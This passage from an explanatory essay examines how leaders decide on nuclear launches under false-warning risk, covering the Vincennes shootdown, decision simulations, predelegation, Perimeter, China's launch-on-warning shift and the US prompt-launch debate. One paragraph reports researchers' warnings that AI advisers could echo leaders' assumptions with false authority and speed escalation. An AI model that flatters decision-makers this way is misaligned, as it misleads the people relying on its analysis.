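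Under either explanation, this was not automation bias in the usual sense, because Rogers relied on his crew's spoken reports rather than on the data from his combat system. A busy captain has to rely on such reports, but these were less accurate than the data. According to the investigation, he might not have fired if he had relied on the data alone. A president on an emergency conference call would be in much the same position, relying on officers to describe what they see.

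The reports Rogers received were also less independent than they sounded. Several people told him that the aircraft was a threat, but at least some of them had already heard that it was an F-14. In terms of the earlier example, he may have multiplied the odds several times because of a single mistake.

David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, had looked at the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. By his later account, he was astonished when the Vincennes announced that it would fire, but he did not press the point. An emergency conference is meant to collect independent judgments like Carlson's, but his did no good because he stayed quiet.

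The comparison with a missile warning has limits. Rogers had to think about his own crew's survival, and nuclear warning officers don't usually have to fight a battle while they assess the data. Bad weather or a wrong turn can also put a harmless aircraft on a threatening course, but there is no close equivalent for hundreds of missiles. Still, Rogers's crew had training, good equipment and a real sense of responsibility, so the case is better evidence than most experiments about whether these are enough to prevent a misreading.

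### Volunteers in the president's chair

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built a virtual-reality simulation of the president's decision. They ran their studies in late 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to the project's page, *The Nuclear Biscuit* (Princeton SGS). In the simulation, an alarm sounds and an officer takes the participant, playing the president, to a secure facility. There, a digital clock counts down from fifteen minutes while Strategic Command explains the situation (D'Agostino 2022, *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*).

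The participant receives three strike options. One adviser suggests delegating launch authority to the vice president in case the president is killed. The simulation ends when the military aide shows the codes needed to order a launch, and the participant never learns what happens next. Kütt told a Guardian reporter that most people picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond" (article reprinted in ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*).

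*Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (Weiner, 2024) describes one experiment and two controlled observations. Weiner concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president facing an incoming attack would meet basic expectations of rationality. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) provides transcripts of what participants did and of interviews with them afterwards, so other researchers can test that conclusion.

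The participants' choices alone can't show how well they judged the warning. A participant who believes the attack is real and orders a strike may be carrying out the threat that nuclear deterrence depends on. The simulation also never establishes whether the warning is true, so no one can score participants as right or wrong about it. The interviews may be more revealing, because they can show whether participants ever considered that the alarm might be false.

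The simulation has also impressed officials such as Richard Burt, a former arms control negotiator, who said that people "come out a changed person". His comment is evidence that the simulation feels realistic, but not that volunteers behave in it as a president would.

### How the list changes the choice

The three strike options may explain part of what Kütt saw. In a separate survey experiment, Weiner compared people who were offered only strikes of different sizes with people who were also offered an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when they saw that option, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025). Most of the change came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Weiner took this to mean that they wanted to decline but, in the crisis, did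 not think to say so.

Respondents may also have treated the list as the rules of the exercise. They had little reason to think a fourth answer was allowed, whereas a president can always refuse to launch. But presidents also get their list under pressure, from officers whose job is to present strikes. Weiner wants every briefing to present the option not to launch as prominently as the others, and Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, suggested adding "pause and verify". Even Chambers and colleagues, who defended the prompt launch option, wrote that the conference should not be structured in a way that pressures a president to decide. A more balanced list has no obvious downside, whichever explanation of the survey is right.

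Adding a worse option can push people the other way. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues surveyed 2,957 American adults in September and October 2024 about an imaginary war with Iran (*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, 2026). The United States would win the ground war, but between 100 and 40,000 American soldiers would die, depending on the version. A nuclear strike would end the war at once and kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. Another version mentioned political tension and public opposition to the war instead of American deaths.

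The scenario came from a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino. In that study, about 56 percent of Americans preferred a strike that killed 100,000 civilians to losing 20,000 soldiers, and about 48 percent still did when the strike killed 2 million. In the newer survey, support for the larger strike rose with the number of soldiers at risk, but it was significant even when that number was only 100.

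Slovic, Peterson and colleagues then offered everyone both strikes alongside the ground war. Support for the strike that killed 100,000 rose because it now looked mild beside the other, which psychologists call a decoy effect. The clearest test comes from people who had first seen only the smaller strike. They could already have chosen it, so adding a worse alternative should not have made it more attractive. People who had first seen only the larger strike now had a less deadly option, so some could change their answer without being inconsistent.

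In the president's briefing, someone reads out options for strikes of different sizes in about a minute. A limited strike that would horrify a president if presented alone may sound restrained after a description of the largest option.

### When the numbers stop meaning anything

Psychic numbing is the loss of feeling as the number of victims grows. The first 100 deaths feel enormous, but another 100 feel like nothing when 1,000,000 people have already died. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues tested one consequence of this and found more support for a strike that cut American military losses from 8,000 to zero than for one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both saved 8,000 soldiers.

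In *The caveman and the bomb in the digital age* (2020), psychologist Paul Slovic and Stanford security researcher Herbert Lin saw little evidence that people's ways of thinking had changed since Einstein called for new ones after the first atomic bombs. Fast, intuitive feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of deaths, so a leader who relies on them in a hurry may feel much the same about a strike that kills five million people and one that kills fifty million. Slower thinking can also fail if the leader lets one easily defended reason, such as protecting their own troops, outweigh everything else.

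Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, extended the argument to current AI systems, which they warned could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, similarly worried that AI would repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with the seeming authority of objective analysis. Either process could make leaders more likely to believe a false warning, even before any sensor reported it.

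Psychic numbing and information overload would probably matter at different moments. Numbing affects the choice between strikes, or between a strike and nothing, after a president has accepted that the attack is real. It has no bearing on a duty officer's judgment of whether sunlight caused a satellite's alarm. Overload is more likely in the days before an alarm, when leaders are following intelligence reports, news and social media. In the first ten minutes of Blair's timeline, the president's problem is closer to having too little information, because the briefing is a short spoken summary based on one kind of sensor.

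### From volunteers to presidents and officers

None of these experiments can show how likely a president is to launch on a false warning. Volunteers know that nobody will die, have not spent decades in politics, and will not have to explain their decision to anyone. Real fear might make a president more cautious than the volunteers or more inclined to strike back, but no ethics committee would approve the study needed to find out. The Iran surveys resemble a missile warning even less because respondents had no urgent deadline and were choosing whether to use nuclear weapons first. Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, co-wrote one of the surveys. Drawing on it in NTI's *Risky Business*, he suggested requiring presidents to consult widely, when time allows, before using nuclear weapons first.

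The experiments are better at showing which changes affect decisions but should not, such as an extra line on a list, than at showing how large the effects would be in a president. High office probably would not remove these effects, because pilots and doctors show similar weaknesses in their own fields. But a survey of thousands of people measures an average effect, and a launch decision depends on one person, whose temperament may matter more.

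There is a stronger case that warning officers differ from study volunteers, since they train for this task and have dismissed many false alarms. But in most attack drills the right answer is that the attack is real, and on actual shifts every attack warning so far has been false. Neither gives them proper practice at telling real attacks from false alarms. A drill in which some warnings were false, and the officers did not know which, would test that skill more directly than any study of volunteers.

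## How have states tried to avoid deciding in minutes?

Nuclear-armed states have avoided deciding in minutes mainly by making sure they could still retaliate later. Britain hides a missile submarine at sea. President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch authority if its leaders died. For decades China planned to absorb an attack and answer it later, though it now seems to be moving towards launching on warning. These arrangements reduce the pressure on a leader during an attack, but either someone else must make the hard judgment or the leader must make it earlier, with less information.

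### Britain's sealed letters

Britain has no missiles in silos, and since 1969 it has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol. Its governments have said since 1998 that the missiles aboard are at several days' notice to fire. An enemy could destroy every target in Britain without hitting that submarine, so a prime minister would gain very little by firing before the warheads landed.

The attack might still kill everyone who could order the submarine to fire, so each new prime minister handwrites a "letter of last resort" to the commander of each of Britain's four missile submarines. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander may open it only after losing contact with Britain and concluding that the government no longer exists. The historian Peter Hennessy reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

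British prime ministers can reportedly tell a submarine's commander in a letter to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgment, or to place the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office. An enemy therefore can't count on the commander having been told not to retaliate, even if the prime minister has given that instruction.

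A prime minister writing this letter has days to think and can ask anyone for advice. But the letter has to cover an attack that hasn't happened. The prime minister can't know who will carry out the attack, whether it will be deliberate, or how many people will survive, and the commander who opens the letter may not know much more.

False alarms are still possible, because a commander could mistake a long communications failure for the end of the British state. This is much less dangerous than a false missile warning, since the commander can keep listening for days and try other channels. British crews also reportedly need no code from London to unlock their missiles. That lets them fire after London has been destroyed, but Britain has to rely on their discipline to prevent an unauthorised launch.

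Submarines offer this protection only if an enemy can't find them. China continually keeps one of its six Type 094 missile submarines at sea, but CSIS, a Washington research centre, judged in *Is the Hunt Back On?* that this force would probably not survive an attack. Missile range also matters. In July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired what analysts believe was a JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometres. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) says that is enough to reach Alaska or Hawaii from waters near China, but not the American mainland. A submarine with this missile would have to enter more dangerous waters to threaten Washington. The Pentagon thinks China has already replaced the JL-2s on its submarines with a longer-range missile.

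Submarines allow a leader to wait before deciding, but a submarine near an enemy's coast can leave the enemy's leader almost no time to decide.

### Eisenhower's advance permission

Eisenhower worried that an attack might kill the president or cut off his communications before he could respond. His solution was predelegation, authorising senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. A February 1957 draft, reproduced in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Draft), limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the president at once. Eisenhower approved guidelines that May, and officials spent the next three years turning them into instructions.

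Burr (2001) published the instructions, with some passages still secret, in a second collection of declassified records. The commanders given this authority included the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could use it only when they had no time or no way to reach the president, and it lapsed as soon as they could reach him or his successor. The instructions listed the kinds of attack that would justify a nuclear response, such as missiles fired at the United States from a submarine, a nuclear attack on American territory, or a major assault on large American forces abroad.

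Eisenhower went over the drafts himself because he didn't want anyone to assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". At a meeting in June 1958 he said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", although he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

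The Atlantic commander's version of the instructions, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, dealt with retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. The commander had to confirm by a set procedure that the attack had "in fact occurred", which is a stricter condition than launch on warning requires. He also had to warn the crews of manned forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

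The instructions were looser about attacks on American forces overseas. Burr pointed out that they mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks, so the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if a Soviet invasion was overwhelming his troops. Eisenhower accepted this with reservations, partly because he did not expect Soviet leaders to start a war that would destroy them.

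Commanders also often lost contact with Washington when it had not been attacked. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, was regularly out of contact for part of the day. He passed the authority on to the next level of command, whose ships and bases regularly lost contact with him in Hawaii. A communications failure met only one of the two conditions for firing. The other was a commander's own judgment that a major attack had begun. The authority had also spread well beyond Eisenhower's six or seven readers.

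Secrecy limited predelegation's value as a deterrent, because Soviet planners could still hope that killing the president would prevent a response. But Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought the instructions would leak and that allied governments might react by restricting American nuclear weapons or expelling American forces.

Historians knew of the instructions by the early 1980s, but the first documentary proof appeared in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Kennedy and Johnson seem to have kept the arrangement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, whose unnamed sources said parts of it still existed in 1998. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) wrote in *Out of the Loop* that presidents up to Reagan delegated launch authority in various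 circumstances. These delegations complicate the usual account of sole authority, because a president with sole control of nuclear weapons can choose to share it.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union put Perimeter into service in the mid-1980s. Its nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests a machine that launches missiles by itself, but Schwartz and Horowitz, two political scientists, described it as semi-autonomous. In their account it worked in this order:

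1. Someone switched the system on.
2. Radiation, earthquake and air-pressure sensors looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they found one, the system checked for a working communications link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If there was no link, the system treated the leaders as dead and gave launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

The official could then decide whether to launch. In most accounts, special command rockets would launch first and fly across the country, broadcasting the order to the surviving missiles.

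There is little evidence for this description. Both *Out of the Loop* and a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), cite a 2009 Wired article by Nicholas Thompson. Thompson's main source was Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter. Yarynich had direct knowledge, and his account is probably the best available, but later accounts that agree with it do not independently confirm it if they all rely on him.

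Other Soviet veterans disagreed about the human role. In interviews for a Pentagon-funded history in the early 1990s, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the missile forces, described a system that could launch everything automatically during a crisis. Viktor Surikov, a weapons designer, said that he and his colleagues had designed an automatic system but that the military leadership had rejected it. They may have been talking about different designs. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty, but that does not establish how much of it is automatic.

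Yarynich also argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A Soviet leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that the country would retaliate even if he died. An explosion on one's own territory is also much easier to confirm than a launch on the other side of the world.

The logic is sound, and it fits the Soviet practice of waiting for explosions that Podvig described. But the argument comes from someone who helped build the system, and it concerns how leaders ought to have felt. No public evidence shows that a Soviet leader ever held back because of Perimeter. Perimeter can't explain the calm response to Petrov's alarm in 1983, because it was not yet in service. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders but did little to discourage an American strike.

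The danger is that one event could meet several of the conditions at once. If the system was on during a crisis, an accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow could trigger the sensors and also cut the link to the leadership. The bunker crew would then have to decide whether to fire with no superior to ask. Unlike a missile crew that launches on warning, they would know that an explosion had occurred. But if the attacker had made a mistake or wanted to stop, there might be nobody left in Moscow to tell them. A few American writers have nevertheless called for the United States to build a similar system.

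### China's delayed retaliation

China has said since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first. For most of that time it had a small arsenal and stored its warheads apart from its missiles. After an attack, surviving units would have had to collect warheads, fit them and fire, perhaps days later. A false alarm could not easily have caused a nuclear war, because China had almost nothing ready to launch and did not plan to launch before an attack landed.

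Waiting works only if some weapons would survive an attack and the enemy believes they would. The CSIS analysis modeled an American first strike on China. It predicted that even if China filled its new silos with missiles that already had warheads fitted, no more than two or three ICBMs would survive unless China could launch them before impact. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and an American president who relied on them would risk losing several cities if they were wrong. But a Chinese planner seeing the same estimate might conclude that waiting had become too risky.

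La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) relays a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which some military researchers doubted that China's arsenal would survive an American strike guided by artificial intelligence. The studies do not establish that anyone can yet use artificial intelligence to find China's mobile or hidden missiles.

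### China's move towards launching on warning

The Pentagon calls China's new posture "early warning counterstrike" and describes it as similar to launch on warning. In *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Department of Defense assesses that China probably made progress towards this capability in 2024 and will keep training for it through the rest of the decade. That was still the latest edition of the annual report in November 2026, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*.

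China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the satellite report later. In December 2024 Chinese forces launched several ICBMs from a training centre in quick succession, as a launch before impact would require. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos with solid-fuel missiles.

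These times are close to those in Blair's American timeline, but China's decision window remains unknown because nobody has published how long it would take to reach Xi Jinping, agree on a response and transmit the order. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*, judged that China was probably adopting the posture but could not say how much authority it would delegate or how much checking it would require. Delegation and checking matter more to the risk of an accidental launch than a few seconds of satellite time.

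Other analysts were more cautious about how far China had gone. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, found that China had the sensors, ready missiles and command structure for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture, but did not appear to have adopted it yet. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, wrote that his team at the Federation of American Scientists had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm the 100 loaded silos. He noted that the Pentagon might have secret sources.

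The warhead estimates are also hard to reconcile with a force on alert. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, reported in June 2026 that China had loaded hundreds of missiles into its three silo fields, according to *China defends nuclear policy amid scrutiny of arsenal expansion* (Mahmud, 2026). But El Cronista reported SIPRI's estimate that about 34 of China's roughly 620 warheads were deployed. If both figures are right, most of the missiles in the silos have no warheads, and China would have to fit warheads before it could launch those missiles on warning.

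Chinese officials have not publicly confirmed the change. Chen Xi, a Defence Ministry spokesperson, said in June 2026 that China's nuclear policy was "stable, consistent and predictable" and that China kept its forces at the minimum it needed. When reporters asked about the loaded silos, Lin Jian of the Foreign Ministry did not address the details, according to The Edge Singapore, and accused Washington of inventing a "pretext for speeding up the upgrade of US nuclear power". Cheng cited Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, who argued that China was strengthening its still limited force because it thought American policymakers were undermining strategic stability.

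China could adopt launch on warning and still say it would never use nuclear weapons first, since the enemy would have fired already. But if the warning were false, China would start a nuclear war while believing it was keeping its promise. China's old plan protected it from this mistake because it would wait for an actual attack before launching.

A central question is therefore whether China will require two kinds of sensor to agree. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, thought it probably would not enforce such a rule strictly. Chinese researchers have worked on software that combines readings from many sensors into one result. This can filter out errors in any single sensor, but officers who see only the combined result may not know whether a satellite and a radar both detected missiles or whether one strong false signal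 produced it. In the earlier numerical example, the odds of a real attack were 2 to 1 if both sensors detected missiles, but 1 to 500 if only one did.

Richter and Tom based their conclusion mostly on technical papers and on the absence of public discussion about safeguards, which is weak evidence about a secret system. They acknowledged that they could not be highly confident. Korda, by contrast, took the Pentagon's description of satellites and radars to suggest a system like the American and Russian ones.

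China's military seems to value speed. Richter and Tom cited a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence, in which the main worry was missing a real attack. They also cited a Rocket Force research official who won praise for removing security measures that slowed command. But they found Chinese experts who took false alarms seriously, too. In 2021 a writer in the military's newspaper used the alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces.

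A cheaper safeguard is to tell other countries about missile tests in advance. China notified the United States before it fired an ICBM into the Pacific in September 2024, but the Pentagon reported that China had refused to make such notices routine. China does have a notification agreement with Russia that covers some launches. The notice also has to reach the radar crews, which did not happen before Norway's 1995 rocket launch.

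### Neighbours a few minutes apart

Between close neighbours there may be no time to launch on warning, however good the sensors are. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 700 kilometres apart. Over such a short distance, a rough formula gives the flight time of a missile on its most efficient path, where *R* is the distance and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity:

*t* = √(2*R* ÷ *g*) = √(1,400,000 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 378 seconds

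That is a little over six minutes, and the time the engines burn adds roughly one more. With Blair's ten minutes before the decision and ten after it, the window would be:

7 − 10 − 10 = −13 minutes

If Indian or Pakistani officials did everything three times as fast as the Americans in Blair's account, their leader would have about twenty seconds to decide. Many likely targets are much closer to the border than the capitals are.

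Neither India nor Pakistan can sensibly depend on launch on warning, so both need weapons that would survive an attack. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first and is building up a force of missile submarines. Pakistan has made no such promise and relies heavily on mobile missiles that it can disperse. Both have traditionally kept most of their warheads off their missiles in peacetime, but dispersing missiles and fitting warheads in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. Pakistan's short-range battlefield missiles add pressure to delegate launch authority, because their crews might lose the weapons or their communications before an order arrived. Pakistani officials say that control remains centralized.

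On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and landed more than 100 kilometres inside the country without killing anyone. A 2005 agreement required the two governments to warn each other about ballistic missile tests, but it did not cover cruise missiles. India took two days to admit the accident publicly. Pakistani officers tracked the missile and did not retaliate. The countries were not in a crisis, and a single missile looked little like a first strike.

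India and Pakistan were fighting in May 2025 when India fired BrahMos missiles at Nur Khan, an air base near the headquarters of Pakistan's military. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the armed forces had had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead. He had a political reason to stress the danger, since he was praising Donald Trump for helping to end the fighting. But no sensor could have detected whether the warhead was nuclear, so Pakistan learned that it was conventional only when it exploded.

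## Should the United States give up the option to launch before impact?

The United States could probably give up the option to launch before impact without losing much deterrence, provided that its submarines stay hidden and someone who can give them orders survives the attack. The case for physically disabling the missiles so that they take hours or days to launch is weaker, because in a crisis both sides might hurry to make theirs ready again. American governments have considered and rejected both steps, and the United States still had the option to launch before impact in late 2026.

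### Ways of giving it up

A president could privately tell the military to stop planning for a launch before impact, or could announce the change publicly. Either step would change only the policy, and the missiles would stay ready to fire. De-alerting goes further by making a physical or procedural change so that missiles take longer to launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists has suggested using the safety switches that maintenance crews already turn to block a launch while they work in a silo. To put the missiles back on alert, crews would have to drive to every silo and turn the switches back. Chambers and colleagues expected de-alerting proposals generally to delay a launch by many hours or days. The most drastic step would be to retire the silo missiles.

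Ordering missiles to wait until after impact is different from de-alerting them, though people on both sides often argue as if the two were the same. A missile under orders to wait can still leave its silo a few minutes after the first warhead explodes, which a de-alerted missile can't do. Some of the best-known objections apply only to de-alerting.

### The case against the option

Critics of the option argue that the president can wait after a warning, because the United States could still retaliate with submarines and bombers if the attack is real, and waiting avoids a nuclear war if the warning is false. In *Launch Under Attack* (War on the Rocks, 2023), Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp of MIT counted about 1,000 warheads on American submarine missiles and hundreds more that bombers could deliver. They concluded that the option makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false,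 since a president would respond to a real attack anyway. Launching early also would not reduce the number of incoming warheads that exploded on American soil.

The argument holds only if a president or successor is alive and able to reach the submarines, and the attacker has not held back weapons that an early American strike could destroy.

Even a correct warning of a launch can mislead. On 10 January 1984, a Minuteman missile's guidance computer malfunctioned, and the crew received a message that the missile was starting to launch itself. Security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied there had been a real risk, but Montoya and Kemp asked whether anyone could guarantee that a Russian missile would never launch by accident. American sensors would detect such a launch but would not show whether the warhead was armed. One missile probably would not provoke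 a full American response, so an accidental launch is less dangerous than a false report of hundreds of missiles.

Three former heads of Strategic Command, George Lee Butler, Eugene Habiger and James Cartwright, have argued for dropping the option to launch before impact. George W. Bush and Barack Obama also called for reducing or ending it, but it was still in place when each left office.

In 2009 William Perry and James Schlesinger chaired a commission that rejected de-alerting and recommended giving the American and Russian presidents more time to decide. By 2016 Perry was calling for the United States to scrap its ICBMs because they could set off an accidental war. Blair and Global Zero proposed a force designed only for deterrence, with a stronger command system and about 650 deployed weapons, two-thirds fewer than the United States had. Retiring the silo missiles would mean that a president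 no longer had to decide whether to launch them before incoming warheads arrived.

### What launching early would achieve

Montoya and Kemp also argued that the silo missiles could serve their purpose after an attack. They simulated Russian strikes on all 400 missiles, using one, two or three warheads per silo, and also every ballistic missile Russia had deployed. They ran each attack 10,000 times and favoured the attacker by assuming that no Russian missile failed and that no explosion disrupted the next warhead.

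About 205 American missiles survived the smallest attack and 102 survived the largest. The largest attack used nearly 1,000 more warheads than the smallest but destroyed only about 100 more missiles.

They then considered what the 400 missiles would do if the president launched them all on warning. They counted 138 Russian nuclear sites that American planners would want to destroy: 126 silos, seven bases for mobile missiles, three for bombers and two for submarines. Each silo had one aim point and each base had two, with two warheads for every aim point:

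(126 × 1 × 2) + (12 × 2 × 2) = 252 + 48 = 300 warheads

That left 100 warheads for other targets, such as leadership sites and war industry. But if Russia had already fired all its missiles, the 300 would mostly hit empty silos and bases, as Odom had objected in 1979. If the United States waited instead, its surviving missiles would carry 102 warheads for the other targets, two more than after an early launch. Launching early would therefore have almost no advantage over waiting in this scenario.

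The close match between 102 and 100 holds only for the largest attack. If Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, it would use 400 of the roughly 1,400 warheads in the largest attack, and many of its missiles could still be in their silos. Launching early would then look more useful. If the president waited, the 205 surviving missiles might be too few to hit every target, though submarine warheads could make up the difference. The simulation also doesn't show whether anyone could still send an order to the surviving missiles.

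### The case for keeping the option

Defenders answer that the option is valuable even if no president ever uses it. Adam Lowther of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies and Derek Williams, a B-52 officer, replied to Montoya and Kemp in the War on the Rocks article *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*. Like Harold Brown in 1971, they argued that doubt about whether the silos would be empty helps deter an attack. Russia could hope to destroy the missiles only by committing a large part of its force at once and gambling that the president would hesitate.

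Without the option, they argued, Russia could use fewer warheads by firing a first wave, checking by satellite which silos had survived, and firing again at those. But this works only if the surviving American missiles stay in the ground between the waves. Under a policy of waiting for impact, the president could launch them as soon as the first wave had landed.

The two-wave argument therefore counts heavily against de-alerting and much less against a change of policy. Lowther and Williams tied the policy change to de-alerting by claiming that only de-alerting would prove that the option was gone. Russia might want that proof, but the United States can reduce its own risk of launching on a false alarm without providing it.

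Chambers and colleagues thought that speed itself helped deter an attack. A Russian leader planning a disarming strike would need to believe that Washington would back down afterwards. That would be harder to believe of a president who had only minutes to decide whether to fire hundreds of weapons. This account is plausible, but the haste it relies on also makes a false alarm dangerous.

Lowther and Williams also doubted that submarines could guarantee retaliation. Only some of them are at sea at any time, and non-nuclear cruise missiles could destroy the rest in port, along with bombers on the ground. Better sensors and underwater drones might eventually find the submarines on patrol. Montoya and Kemp saw no evidence of this and said a president could restore the option if it happened.

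Lowther and Williams expected a Russian attack to begin with strikes on the warning satellites and the command system. If they are right, officers could no longer confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor, so the option to launch before impact might be hardest to use when the United States most needed it.

Other defenders distinguish between having the option and relying on it. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, did so in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010), though he accepted that critics had fair grounds to call the alert "hair-trigger", since both countries kept missiles ready to launch within minutes. Chambers and colleagues, citing the former Pentagon official Franklin Miller among others, wrote that American forces and plans give a president little reason to launch the silo missiles early in most circumstances. If so, the United States would also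 lose little in most circumstances by giving up the option.

### The race to re-alert

If a crisis began after the United States and Russia had both disabled their silo missiles, each would want its missiles working again before the other could attack, and whichever side was ahead might be tempted to strike first. The Obama administration gave this reason for keeping ICBMs on alert in its 2010 nuclear review. Chambers and colleagues added that the race to restore missiles would bring nuclear weapons into the crisis earlier, when mistakes were already more likely. Crews who no longer trained for daily alert duty might also be less competent when the missiles returned to service.

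The 1991 stand-down doesn't settle whether this would happen. Ford pointed out that the two governments planned to scrap most of the weapons involved and kept other missiles on alert. Neither has ever taken its whole force off alert while intending to keep the weapons.

A race to re-alert would be most dangerous for a country that depended on its disabled missiles. This objection is weaker for the United States while its submarines remain on patrol, because an attacker who destroyed every silo would still face retaliation from the sea. Chambers and colleagues themselves wanted better plans for sending more submarines to sea and preparing bombers in a crisis. Those steps are a kind of re-alerting that the current force already needs, and Russia would notice them too.

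Russia relies more on land-based missiles, and Chambers and colleagues doubted that it would agree to de-alert them, but they thought a joint arrangement might still be worth pursuing. They also saw little sign that Russia or China feared a surprise American attack, since both kept most of their mobile missiles and submarines at base in peacetime. They therefore did not expect American de-alerting to reassure either country much.

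### The study Congress ordered

The study by Chambers and colleagues came out of a compromise in Congress. The House had wanted to examine the benefits and risks of relying less on launch under attack. After negotiations between the House and Senate, Congress used the defence act for 2019 to request a broader study of how to give the president more time for any nuclear decision. The Pentagon gave the work to IDA in December 2018, and the team finished in June 2019.

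The team interviewed 33 experts, including retired heads of Strategic Command and current and former officials from the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House Military Office. It tested its ideas in a workshop and then in two table-top exercises, in which participants talked through an invented crisis. The team assessed each idea by how much time pressure it would relieve, how it would affect other policy aims, and whether it was affordable and practical.

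This is mostly evidence about what informed people think. The authors acknowledged that many of their conclusions were "subjective", and said that later research should hear more from intelligence agencies, regional commanders and former senior political leaders. Former political leaders could have been especially useful because their old jobs made them responsible for deciding or advising on a launch. Many of the experts had worked inside the system they were judging, which gave them knowledge that outsiders lacked but perhaps also a reason to trust the system.

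Chambers and colleagues identified four ways to relieve the pressure:

1. Give leaders more time to gather information and deliberate.
2. Help them use the available time better.
3. Reduce their perceived need to decide before the time runs out.
4. Remove the option of deciding within that time.

They supported the first three and rejected the fourth.

Better sensors would give leaders little extra time because missile flight times set the limit. The study concluded that even perfect detection would add only "seconds or minutes". The team therefore thought the United States could prioritize preventing false alarms and protecting the warning system from hackers. They expected more benefit from watching for signs of an attack before launch, such as unusual movements of nuclear forces. During the Cold War, analysts knew what routine Soviet activity looked like, but that expertise had since declined.

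This earlier warning could give advisers hours to prepare, but it could also make them more likely to believe a false alarm soon afterwards. Chambers and colleagues accepted that officials might read too much into an enemy's movements, but considered the risk manageable because such signs would prompt planning rather than a launch.

They expected better preparation to bring the greatest benefit for the lowest cost. Senior advisers could take part in an exercise every year, and a former politician or a friend of the president could stand in if the president was too busy. Officials could also write a handbook before any crisis, covering each nuclear-armed adversary, the decisions that might arise and the responses the president would or would not consider.

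Chambers and colleagues recommended reducing the perceived need to decide quickly through communications that could survive an attack and plans to protect more of the nuclear force. They called a mobile ICBM the most straightforward way to make the force much harder to destroy. But it would be expensive and politically unpopular, so they suggested only that the Air Force leave room for a mobile version of its next missile. More non-nuclear weapons could also give a president another way to destroy an urgent target in some regional conflicts.

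Most critics of the option could accept these recommendations, which would help most in a regional war, where the president might have hours or days and where the team thought American nuclear use was more likely. They would help less in a massive surprise attack, because rehearsal would help the president use Blair's seven minutes better without adding any time.

Chambers and colleagues rejected an end to prompt launch, endorsing the conclusions of the 2009 commission and the 2010 review. They saw two possible reasons to reconsider, a greater risk of accidental war or a safer world, but wrote that the risk was falling and the world was becoming less safe. Few people would argue that the world had become safer. But the claim that the risk of accidental war was falling fits poorly with the rest of the study, which describes possible hacking of the warning system, weapons that existing sensors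 might miss and senior advisers with little practice.

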